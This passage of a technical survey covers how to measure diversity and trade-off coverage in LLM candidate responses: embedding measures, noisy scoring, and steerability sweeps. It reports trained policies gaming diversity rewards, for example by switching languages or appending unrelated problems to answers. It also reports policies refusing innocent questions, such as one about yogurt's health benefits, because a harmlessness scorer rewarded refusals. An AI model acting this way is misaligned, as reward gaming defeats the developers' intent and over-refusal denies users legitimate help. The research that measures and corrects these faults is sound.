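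The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. If both vectors have length 1, this is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity. For a candidate set of n responses, the pairwise similarities form an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal because each response is identical to itself.

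### Mean distance, Vendi score and determinant

The simplest summary is the mean pairwise cosine distance, which *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) defines as

D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the sum is over all pairs with i < j. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, also include each response's zero distance from itself. This lowers the result by 6% for sixteen responses and by 25% for four, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

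*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes an effective number of distinct responses instead. It uses the eigenvalues of K/n, which describe how the set's content is divided among independent directions in the embedding space. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on add up to 1, and the score is

V = exp(−Σ λₖ ln λₖ).

This is the formula for the effective number of winning responses, with eigenvalues in place of winning shares. V is 1 if all responses are identical and n if their embeddings are all at right angles to each other.

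The third measure is the determinant of K, the product of its eigenvalues. It equals the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two responses with similarity s, it is 1 − s². The measure comes from determinantal point processes, which draw a random subset from a larger collection with probability proportional to the subset's determinant, so similar items rarely appear together.

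Suppose that set E contains two pairs of near-duplicates, with these similarities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1 |

In set F, all four responses differ, and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The eigenvalues of K are 2.18, 1.78, 0.02 and 0.02 for E, and 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for F.

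| Measure | E: two tight clusters | F: four different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance | 0.607 | 0.500 |
| Vendi score | 2.10 | 2.93 |
| Determinant | 0.0016 | 0.3125 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0.02 | 0.50 |

E is about a fifth more diverse than F by mean distance, although E contains only two ideas. Four of its six pairs lie across the gap between the clusters, and their large distances outweigh the two tiny ones. The mean pairwise distance between reward vectors has the same weakness. The determinant falls almost to 0 because each pair of near-duplicates produces an eigenvalue of 0.02. E's Vendi score is about 2, the correct number of distinct responses.

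However, the determinant can penalize duplicates too heavily. A set with three completely different responses and an exact copy of one of them has a determinant of 0, the same as a set of four identical responses. The first set's Vendi score is 2.83. The determinant also tends to shrink as sets grow, so its values are comparable only between sets of the same size.

These differences also appear with real text. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread among them, and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77 for the Vendi score, 0.82 for the mean distance to the nearest neighbour, and 0.88 for the best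 measure, which first links the texts into a graph. Mean pairwise distance did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against it. The logarithm of the determinant ranked simulated data perfectly by the distance between topics, but its correlation fell to 0.24 on Wikipedia. The measures may rank differently on candidate sets of four or sixteen responses, which are far smaller than the sets tested.

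### Word sequences and counts of distinct answers

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. N-gram diversity, often called Distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number of n-grams. It needs no embedding model, but it depends only on wording. Four paraphrases of one answer, as in set C, can share very few four-word sequences and so score as highly diverse.

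*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared n-gram diversity, embedding distance and a judging model's ratings on sets of ten responses. The n-gram measure was near its maximum for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising through all five levels.

A judging model can also count distinct answers directly. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a judging model compares each of 16 responses with one representative of each existing group, and a response that matches none of them starts a new group. The diversity score is the entropy of the group sizes. Ideally, this count would find one group in C, two in E and four in F.

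The result depends on what the judge is asked to compare, which helps if the developer can name the relevant difference. For example, a judge can group replies by whether they recommend a medicine, whereas an embedding mixes this with everything else in the text. Judges can be fairly reliable at this kind of labelling. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 89.9% of story labels, while people agreed with each other on 91.6%.

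### Four combinations of text diversity and trade-off position

Pairs of responses can have high or low embedding diversity and a wide or narrow range of trade-off position, and all four combinations occur. The pairs below are invented, with scores again written as (helpfulness, harmlessness). One pair answers a request for a bedtime story, and the others answer the question about sleeping tablets.

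| Embedding diversity | Range of position | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Wide | A list of substitute medicines with doses (0.95, 0.20) | Advice on sleep habits and a call to a pharmacist (0.55, 0.80) |
| Low | Wide | "I can recommend an over-the-counter tablet to replace your prescription, although it may interact with other medicines" (0.80, 0.40) | "I can't recommend an over-the-counter tablet to replace your prescription, because it may interact with other medicines" (0.25, 0.90) |
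| High | Narrow | A story about a fox who loses her way home (0.85, 0.90) | A story about a girl who repairs a lighthouse (0.85, 0.90) |
| Low | Narrow | The excellent answer in set C (0.88, 0.85) | A paraphrase of it (0.88, 0.85) |

The second pair is the most serious problem for embeddings. The two sentences share a topic and nearly all their words, but one offers a medicine and the other refuses. This may be the most informative comparison in the set for someone studying how users balance helpfulness and harmlessness, but a filter that removes similar responses could delete one of the two sentences.

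Research on negation suggests that the problem is real. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about funding that differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one reverses its meaning but raises the similarity to 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one reason is that the usual definition of semantic similarity relies mainly on topic.

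Refusals can also keep much of the request's topic. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) embedded 100 harmful requests and a refusal of each. The refusals had an average similarity of 0.377 to each other, lower than the 0.519 among the requests, because each named the subject it was rejecting. This suggests that a refusal can be close to a compliant answer on the same topic, although these similarities don't measure that distance. A generic "I can't help with that" would probably be further from the compliant answer.

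Embeddings carry some information about preferences. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used votes from online discussions and found that people were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings were close to that of their own statement. However, people who agree may also write about the same topics in a similar style, and the similarity score cannot separate shared views from shared topics and style.

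The two bedtime stories show the opposite error. Their embeddings may be far apart, but annotators who differ only in how they weigh helpfulness and harmlessness have no reason to choose differently between them. A developer who selected sets of responses by embedding diversity could collect many such pairs without learning anything about the trade-off.

### Temperature and the limits of embedding distance

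Slocum and colleagues compared embedding distance with judged diversity while testing *Soft Preference Learning*, a method that makes a trained model's responses more varied. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model favours text that the base model is likely to produce and also keeps the output spread out. Soft Preference Learning weights these two effects separately. If two responses start out equally likely and 80% of annotators prefer one of them, raising only the weight on spread to 1 would ideally make the model produce the preferred response 80% of the time, instead of almost every time.

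*Soft Preference Learning* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, once with DPO and once with its own method. For each of 500 prompts, it sampled 16 responses and measured the average cosine distance between their embeddings. A judging model also rated small groups of these responses from 1 to 5 for logical disagreement and for diversity of content. At raised temperatures, the paper's method balanced quality and diversity better than DPO for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures.

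The diversity measures did not always agree. Embedding distance and logical disagreement kept increasing with temperature, but judged content diversity fell at the highest temperatures, where the text was breaking down. At a temperature of 1.4, one DPO story about a doctor turned into invented words and fragments of code. The judge often rated such low-quality text as less diverse.

A high embedding distance between responses can mean that the sampler is producing nonsense. Even coherent variety may not help cover a trade-off. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, higher temperatures did not consistently widen the range of values that responses expressed.

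### Training on n-gram and embedding diversity

Using a diversity measure as a training reward is a harder test of the measure, because the policy will exploit any gap between it and what developers want. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. Their method, *Darling*, scores a response's diversity as the share of the other responses in its group that the classifier labels as different. It multiplies this share by the quality reward, then trains the policy with a version of GRPO. They also tried scoring diversity without the classifier, as the share of a response's 4-grams that appear in no other response.

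The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended prompts.

| Training | Distinct answers per prompt | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Quality × 4-gram diversity | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| *Darling* | 5.49 | 96.0% |

GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers but lowered Distinct-4 by only about one percentage point. A developer who tracked only n-gram diversity would have missed most of the loss. The 4-gram reward produced wording almost as varied as *Darling*'s but far fewer distinct answers.

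In competition mathematics, the 4-gram reward also reduced accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it solved 22.5% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO and 26.9% for *Darling*. The policy often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or remarking on the problem's difficulty, which created new word sequences without a new approach to the problem.

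Embedding measures can be gamed in similar ways. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) introduced *DQO* in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. DQO adds the logarithm of the determinant to the total reward for a group of responses. They first trained a model to recommend a city to visit and then sampled 100 recommendations.

| Training | Recommendations out of 100 |
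|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

With mean distance as the reward, two cities made up 85% of the recommendations, much like the two clusters in E. With the determinant, the model recommended eleven cities, but three of them made up 86% of the recommendations. Applying the entropy formula to these counts gives an effective number of 1.1 cities for GRPO, 3.0 for mean distance and 4.6 for the determinant.

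The logarithm of the determinant falls without limit as two responses become identical, so it needs an adjustment before it can serve as a reward. *DQO* adds 1 to each diagonal entry of K before taking the determinant, which raises the logarithm from −6.47 to 2.22 for E and from −1.16 to 2.47 for F. This makes training more stable but greatly weakens the penalty for near-duplicates. When Chen and colleagues added only 0.1 on an instruction-following task, Distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality of a single response fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

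With the full adjustment, *DQO* raised the best-of-ten score on that task from 8.39 to 8.74, and on school mathematics from 87.9 to 91.2. Single-response scores rose slightly on the first task and fell slightly on mathematics. The embedding calculation barely changed training time.

However, when the only quality reward for mathematics was for a correct final answer, the policy learned to solve the problem and then append unrelated material. After solving a question about coins, it added a multiple-choice problem about powers of 5. Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the prompt, but the policy then appended material that seemed related, such as a question about a man's dog after one about the same man's lunch breaks. A reward model that scored the whole response prevented this.

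In *DQO*, people and a judging model also compared the diversity of responses from its method and from ordinary training on 18 prompts. People rated the method's responses at least as diverse on every prompt, and the judge did so on all but one. But the correlation between their scores for individual prompts is only about 0.41, so the judge is better evidence about the average than about any one candidate set.

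*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) discourages clusters by rewarding each response for its distance from its nearest neighbour. To discourage nonsense, it gives this reward only if the response's quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. It also penalises excessive length and switching languages. In E, every response has a near-duplicate, so each would receive almost no diversity reward.

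### Stronger steering can make a set more repetitive

Steering is meant to create useful differences between responses, but it can reduce variety among responses steered the same way. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, 2026) added vectors to a model's activations to produce examples of four faults: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. They needed these examples to train detectors, because well-trained models rarely produce them. They used two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and varied the method and strength of steering.

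The main measure of set-level diversity was how poorly the responses compressed as a single file, because repeated text compresses well. Stronger steering was associated with much lower diversity in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. Vocabulary diversity within single responses declined less, so responses that look normal one at a time can still form a repetitive set.

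Deshpande and colleagues then replaced the faulty examples in each detector's training data with steered ones from the smaller model. They judged each detector by how reliably it ranked real faulty responses above sound ones. For every fault except toxicity, the best of the steered datasets produced a better detector than a dataset made with prompts. But only 29 of the 112 steered datasets did so across the four faults, and datasets that expressed the fault more strongly did not reliably produce better detectors.

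They recommend choosing the steering strength by the harmonic mean of success at producing the fault, coherence and diversity. This mean is low if any of the three is low. Adding n-gram diversity to the other two raised the mean's correlation with detector performance from 0.38 to 0.43 for sycophancy, and from −0.05 to 0.27 for unfaithfulness. These gains are modest and come from only 28 datasets per fault. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone had a higher correlation, 0.60. In a follow-up that steered a single layer of the model, the three-part mean correlated more strongly with detector performance, at 0.62 to 0.65.

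These detectors were trained to recognise a fault, which is a different task from balancing objectives. Each dataset also contained responses steered in one direction, whereas a candidate set for a trade-off would combine several. Strong steering could still spread such a set widely across the trade-off while making the responses at each end nearly interchangeable. A developer can check for this by measuring text diversity separately for each steering direction.

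### Finding duplicates and unscored differences

Embeddings can help find duplicates before anyone collects judgements. A developer can flag pairs above a similarity threshold, then compare their reward vectors. If the scores also match, the developer can drop one response. If the scores differ by more than the scorer's usual error, the developer should keep both, because the pair may be a refusal and a compliant answer. The threshold needs testing on actual response pairs from the same kind of prompt, since responses on the same topic have fairly similar embeddings even when their ideas differ.

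The reverse check is to look for responses with similar scores but distant embeddings, since they may differ in a quality that nobody scored. For the user struggling with a loss, a religious and a secular reply could get the same scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, although many users would strongly prefer one of them. The embeddings might reveal this difference even though the reward vectors would be identical.

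The embedding model determines which differences a diversity score captures. *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool for computing such scores, compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model trained to represent meaning, the mean pairwise distances were almost equal, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the language models. With one trained to represent writing style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the language models.

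Removing irrelevant text before embedding the responses can also help. *More Is Not More* (2026) extracts the opinions from each response so that phrases such as "I agree with your point" don't affect the distances. For the sleeping-tablet question, a developer could extract only the recommendation. Even then, a single similarity score does not identify which properties make two responses alike or different, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) points out. Someone still has to read the flagged pairs and decide whether the difference should be a separate objective.

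## How scoring errors, sample size and averaging distort the measures

The calculations so far assume exact scores and compare sets of four responses to one prompt. In practice, scores contain errors, sampling methods produce different numbers of responses, and developers usually want one figure for thousands of prompts.

### Fronts made of noise

Suppose four responses all deserve a score of (0.70, 0.70), and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. The expected range on each objective is then 0.21. The expected range of trade-off position is 0.15, more than three times set A's 0.045, so with this much noise we couldn't distinguish A from four identical responses, though B's range of 0.75 would still be much larger than expected from noise alone.

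Scoring errors raise the expected best score from 0.700 to about 0.784, because the measure uses the response whose errors most increase its score at each preference weight. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the highest of several equally noisy estimates overstates the true value on average.

Noise also creates a front. Sort the four responses from most to least helpful according to their noisy scores. The first is always non-dominated. The second is non-dominated only if it beats the first on harmlessness, which has a probability of 1/2. The third must beat both, with a probability of 1/3, and the fourth must beat all three, with a probability of 1/4. The expected number on the front is therefore

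1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08.

The expected conflict rate is 50%, and about two of the four responses would appear non-dominated, regardless of the size of the errors. Averaging four independent scorings would halve the expected range to 0.10 but would not change either figure.

Scoring errors can also hide real dominance. C's answer at (0.88, 0.85) dominates B's second response at (0.80, 0.55), but with errors of this size, only 70% of scorings would show it. To account for such errors, *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) assigns a probability to each dominance relation.

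### Scoring twice

The remedy is to choose responses with one score and measure them with another. Here are two invented scorings of the four equally good responses.

| Response | First scoring | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.83, 0.62) | (0.68, 0.66) |
| 2 | (0.74, 0.71) | (0.77, 0.64) |
| 3 | (0.66, 0.80) | (0.65, 0.69) |
| 4 | (0.61, 0.58) | (0.72, 0.78) |

Responses 1 and 3 look like opposite ends of a trade-off in the first scoring, where their positions are 0.175 apart, but they are only 0.03 apart in the second. The gap in helpfulness between responses 1 and 4 falls from 0.22 to −0.04. Over many such sets, the gaps from the second scoring average 0, provided the developer keeps the negative ones.

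Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, applies this idea to the R2 indicator. For each preference weight, his version picks the solution that looks best on the noisy scores, then records its true value. When he raised the maximum error from 0.01 to 0.2 in an example where lower values are better, standard R2 fell from 12.75 to 7.06, so more noise produced a better score. The corrected version worsened slightly, from 12.96 to 13.41.

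*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that extra scores can replace true values, which are not available for text. With three scores per response, the method uses two to choose the winner and the third to measure it, then repeats this with each of the other scores held out and averages the results. If the scoring errors are independent, this average is an unbiased estimate of the result of choosing with two scores. No calculation from the same three scores can give an unbiased estimate of the result of choosing with all three.

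Hypervolume is harder to correct, and Branke leaves the correction for future work. Even if the first scores decide which responses to include, lucky errors in the second scores still inflate the hypervolume. A developer can estimate this effect by scoring one response four times and calculating the hypervolume as if the scores belonged to four different responses. Any excess over the average hypervolume of each score alone is due to noise.

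Scoring twice does not remove errors that both scores share. Shah and Li simulated responses with true scores between 0 and 1 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their estimate had almost no bias when the two errors for each response were independent. The estimate was 0.039 too high when those errors had a correlation of 0.1, and 0.135 too high when the correlation was 0.4. A judge that overrates confident answers will overrate them again on the second call. A reward model normally returns the same number each time, so the second score has to come from a different model.

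### How reliable scores are on each objective

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judging models rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that response. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale and often tied, which can hide differences between candidates.

The reliability of LLM judges varies between objectives. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability values from 0.70 to 0.87 for the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of dialogue, and consistently high values for criteria used to judge summaries. More detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. According to research reviewed in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), judges often apply their own reading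 of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 examples per task ten times on each metric. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. These intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

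A reliability coefficient can mislead when the candidate sets are narrow. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With an error of 0.1, the coefficient for helpfulness is 0.89 in B and 0.02 in A, although the scorer is equally accurate on both. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect for a coefficient common in educational testing. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, that coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied.

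Zhu recommends checking a judge's verdicts against known correct ones and reporting the error rates for each criterion. In a test on short science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 credited 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained. A single accuracy figure would not show that leniency. Developers measuring a trade-off need error rates for each objective, since a judge can be reliable on helpfulness and poor on harmlessness.

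### Comparing sets of different sizes

Adding a response never lowers the hypervolume or the expected best score, so a method that samples sixteen responses has an advantage over one that samples four, even when every score is exact. Scoring errors increase this advantage. Sixteen equally good responses with the errors above would have an expected best score of 0.843, compared with 0.784 for four. The range also tends to grow with the number of responses, but mean pairwise distance and the conflict rate do not, because they average over pairs.

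The fair comparison is at equal size, but discarding twelve of the sixteen responses at random would waste data. Instead, a developer can average the measure M over every subset of size k that can be drawn from the n responses:

M̂ₖ = [1 / C(n, k)] × Σ M(S), over all subsets S with k responses.

C(n, k) is the number of such subsets. If the n responses are independent samples from the same model and prompt, a random subset of k has the same distribution as k fresh samples, so the average is unbiased. *OrderGrad* (2026) proves this for any measure that does not depend on the order of the responses, such as hypervolume. Subsets should not contain the same response twice, since repeats would make the measure too low.

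For the best weighted score, there is no need to list the subsets. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, sort the n scores from lowest to highest and multiply the score in place i by

C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k).

A developer can estimate the expected best of k responses from n sampled ones by multiplying each score by the share of size-k subsets in which it is the highest, then adding up the results. The developer can then average this estimate over preference weights. For pass-or-fail scores, there is provably no unbiased estimate when n is smaller than k, so estimating what sixteen responses would achieve from only four requires further assumptions.

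The choice of k can change the ranking. This table treats each example set as a pool and gives the average hypervolume of its subsets, with a reference point of (0, 0).

| Responses per subset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.315 | 0.748 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.483 | 0.748 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.461 | 0.579 | 0.748 | 0.570 |
| 4 | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.748 | 0.640 |

A beats B when there is one response, but loses once there are two. B leads D slightly until the last row. Developers should set k to the number of responses that annotators will compare.

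Four responses from four steering prompts are not independent samples from one source, and a random subset of a steered set might contain two safety-first responses and none that aims for completeness. If the developer has several responses per steering prompt, each subset should contain one response to each prompt.

### Per-prompt, pooled and average scores

The policy discussed earlier gives reckless answers scoring (0.95, 0.20) to half its prompts and refusals scoring (0.20, 0.95) to the rest, so it averages (0.575, 0.575). The table compares it with two other policies, using hypervolume measured from (0, 0).

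| Responses | Per prompt, then averaged | All prompts pooled | Hypervolume of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reckless answers to half the prompts, only refusals to the rest | 0.190 | 0.340 | 0.331 |
| One reckless answer and one refusal for every prompt | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.331 |
| Only balanced answers, at (0.575, 0.575) | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.331 |

Measuring each prompt separately and then averaging shows how much choice an annotator has on a typical prompt. Only this method distinguishes the first two policies. It is the right method for candidate sets, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt.

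Pooling responses across prompts shows whether the dataset contains good examples of each balance between the objectives, which matters for methods such as *ParetoHqD* that select examples from the whole dataset. But an excellent answer to one easy prompt can dominate the responses to every harder prompt.

Plotting average scores shows what a trained policy delivers overall at each requested weight. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) plots these averages at eleven weights, using one response per prompt. It reports hypervolume, the span of each objective's averages, the number of non-dominated points, and the number of reversals, where an objective's average falls although its weight has risen. The number of non-dominated points is weak evidence of steerability. If a policy ignored the weights and its eleven points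 differed only by independent errors, about three would still appear non-dominated. The same policy would show about five reversals per objective in ten steps, so reversals are more informative.

A developer can report more than one of these figures. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write circuit designs, reports the hypervolume of each trial in its main results. It separately reports the hypervolume of all trials combined, to show how much of the front a method can reach with repeated attempts.

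### Putting objectives on a common scale

Developers who put the objectives on a common scale can hide differences between sets if they take that scale from the set under test. If each set's lowest score on an objective became 0 and its highest became 1, A and B would both have a range of 1 on each. Replacing scores with their ranks within the set would make A and B identical, because their responses are in the same order.

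A safer method is to score a fixed calibration sample of responses to many prompts, calculate each objective's average and standard deviation, and use these to scale every set. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026) follows the same principle by taking the scale from the reference front alone, so the results under evaluation cannot change it.

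For training, *APEX* standardises each objective's scores within the group of outputs for one prompt. Otherwise, the objective with the most varied scores would dominate the update, an effect the paper calls variance hijacking. If harmlessness scores have three times the standard deviation of helpfulness scores and the two are uncorrelated, harmlessness accounts for 90% of the variance of an equally weighted sum. Standardising corrects this, but it also magnifies tiny differences in a set like A, so the standardised scores are unsuitable for measuring coverage.

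### Confidence intervals from resampled prompts

Responses to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty, so 400 responses to 100 prompts provide much less information than 400 independent observations. Shah and Li warn against treating responses or repeated scores as independent and resample whole prompts instead. For a bootstrap confidence interval, the steps are:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the responses and scores for each.
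2. Recalculate the measure.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two sampling methods, developers should use the same prompts for both and resample the per-prompt differences. If the differences in hypervolume over 100 prompts have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% interval for the mean is about 0.006 to 0.054.

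This interval does not account for variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues trained each method five times. On summaries, their own method, *MAESTRO*, had the highest average hypervolume, 1.478 compared with 1.470 for the runner-up. But its standard deviation across runs was 0.111, so the two were effectively tied. On helpfulness and harmlessness, it led 10.59 to 9.48, a gap about five times its standard deviation of 0.22.

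### How a preference for length can hide or invent a trade-off

Suppose two reward models both add 0.10 to the scores of long responses. A long response should score (0.70, 0.60) and a shorter one (0.62, 0.66), so each is better on one objective. With the bonus, the long response scores (0.80, 0.70) and appears to dominate the shorter one, which hides the trade-off.

The same length bonus can also create a false trade-off. Suppose the correct scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.70, 0.70) for a short response and (0.65, 0.50) for a long one, so the short response is better on both objectives. The bonus adds 0.10 to each of the long response's scores, raising them to (0.75, 0.60), and the long response now appears more helpful but less harmless than the short one.

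An equal bonus on both objectives raises a response's level but leaves its trade-off position unchanged. This error therefore doesn't affect the range of position, but it can distort hypervolume and the conflict rate. If one model rewards length and the other penalises it, position changes too, and equally good responses of different lengths will form an artificial front. This combination is plausible, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model favours wordy answers, while newer models can overcorrect and penalise them.

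Shared errors can also make objectives look more alike than they are. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues obtained nearly collinear scores on *UltraFeedback* prompts, but all the scores came from one reward model, which may explain some of the agreement. Length and repetition also make the training results of Tsoi and Dönmez harder to interpret.

Longer answers often contain more information, so subtracting the whole effect of length would be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the link between length and reward is genuine, and that correcting one bias can lead training to exploit another. A better check is to write short and long versions of an answer with the same content and compare their scores on each objective. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests judges for length bias and also measures whether different judges make the same errors, in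 which case adding a second judge gives little protection.

### Re-scoring finished outputs with other reward models

Training a policy on a reward model's scores has the same problem as choosing and measuring responses with a single score. The policy may learn the reward model's errors, and the same model will then overrate the policy's responses. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the outputs of *MAESTRO* and its comparison methods. For each objective, they used a reward model that no method had used in training.

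Under the new scorers, *MAESTRO*, a single policy that takes the preference weights in its prompt, still had the outermost front on both datasets. The front of *Rewards-in-Context* collapsed and fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that *Rewards-in-Context*, which learns to match target scores, had fitted the particular reward models instead of the qualities they were meant to measure. Even under the original scorers, though, it had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails of the five methods in their table, at 6.60.

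The other dataset, HH-RLHF, contains conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the requested weights favoured harmlessness, policies refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals but the new one penalised them, so every method's front became worse on both objectives at the harmless end. A fault in the original scorer had therefore produced part of the original trade-off. Most BeaverTails questions call for a refusal, so Lee and colleagues treat that dataset as the cleaner test.

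Changing one scorer can remove a front. *MAESTRO* gave nearly identical responses at every weight after Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality and trained again. Yet the share of pairs that the quality and faithfulness models ranked the same way barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.8%.

### Reporting checklist

- The scorer for each objective, its error rate, and whether it favours long or short answers
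- The range and hypervolume that scoring errors alone would produce
- Which scores chose the responses and which measured them
- The number of responses per prompt, and the subset size k used for comparisons
- Whether the figure is an average over prompts, a pooled result or a plot of average scores
- The normalisation, the calibration sample behind it, and the reference point
- A confidence interval from resampled prompts and, for trained policies, the variation between runs
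- The results under at least one scorer that played no part in selection or training

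## How coverage in the data could reach the trained policy

Even if a candidate set spans the whole trade-off, the policy trained on it can still give the same kind of answer whatever balance a user requests. To find out whether it does, a developer has to measure the policy's steerability directly.

### Sweeping the requested weight

The basic test is a sweep in which the developer fixes a set of prompts, requests a series of preference weights from 0 to 1, and records the policy's average score on each objective at each weight. The range of these averages shows how far the policy moves on each objective. Repeated runs at a single weight show how much of that range could be chance.

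Each score has to be kept with the weight that produced it. Hypervolume and the expected best score do not depend on that pairing. Suppose a policy has learned to give the four responses in set B, but in reverse order, so that a user who requests w gets the response that suits 1 − w. Its hypervolume is 0.638 and its expected best score is 0.783, the same as for a policy that always delivers the right response. But the average weighted score that users receive falls from 0.783 to 0.448.

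These measures can also be misleading for trained policies. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows this with agents that play three video games. One agent received preference weights as input, but two others did not, so they could not be steered. In two of the three games, an agent without weights had the highest hypervolume, and in one of those it led the steerable agent by 1.33 to 0.37. Expected utility, which assumes that the best solution is always chosen, favoured the same agent in both games.

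One proposal is to measure Spearman's rank correlation between each objective's weight and the agent's score on that objective. The correlation is +1 if every increase in the weight raises the score, and −1 if every increase lowers it. In Tetris, the steerable agent's correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, they were 0.96 for the objective concerning deaths, −0.16 for food and −0.66 for corpses, so giving corpses more weight tended to lower the score on them. The average of the three Snake correlations is 0.05, which would hide both the strong positive correlation for deaths and the negative one for corpses.

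### Responsiveness and side effects

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny but consistent increase can still give a correlation of +1. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, propose a set of measures that also covers the size of the response and its side effects. They trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with five adjustable style objectives: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They raised each objective's weight in turn from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 evenly spaced settings and split the remaining weight equally among the other four.

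The results go into a responsiveness matrix. The entry in row j and column k is the average slope of objective j's score as the weight on objective k rises:

R[j][k] = [1/(M − 1)] × Σ (change in score j between neighbouring settings) / (change in weight k),

where M is the number of settings. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each objective responds to its own weight. The absolute values of the other entries measure how much the remaining objectives move. Selectivity is the average of the first group divided by the average of the second. Rank accuracy is the share of pairs of settings in which the higher weight produced the higher score.

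The experiments compared several points at which training can combine the objectives. The simplest method adds up the weighted rewards at the start. Another estimates an advantage for each objective, which is how much better an action turned out than expected, and then combines the advantages. The table shows averages over three training runs in two simulation systems.

| System and point of combination | Hypervolume | Own response | Response of others | Selectivity | Rank accuracy |
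|---|---|---|---|---|---|
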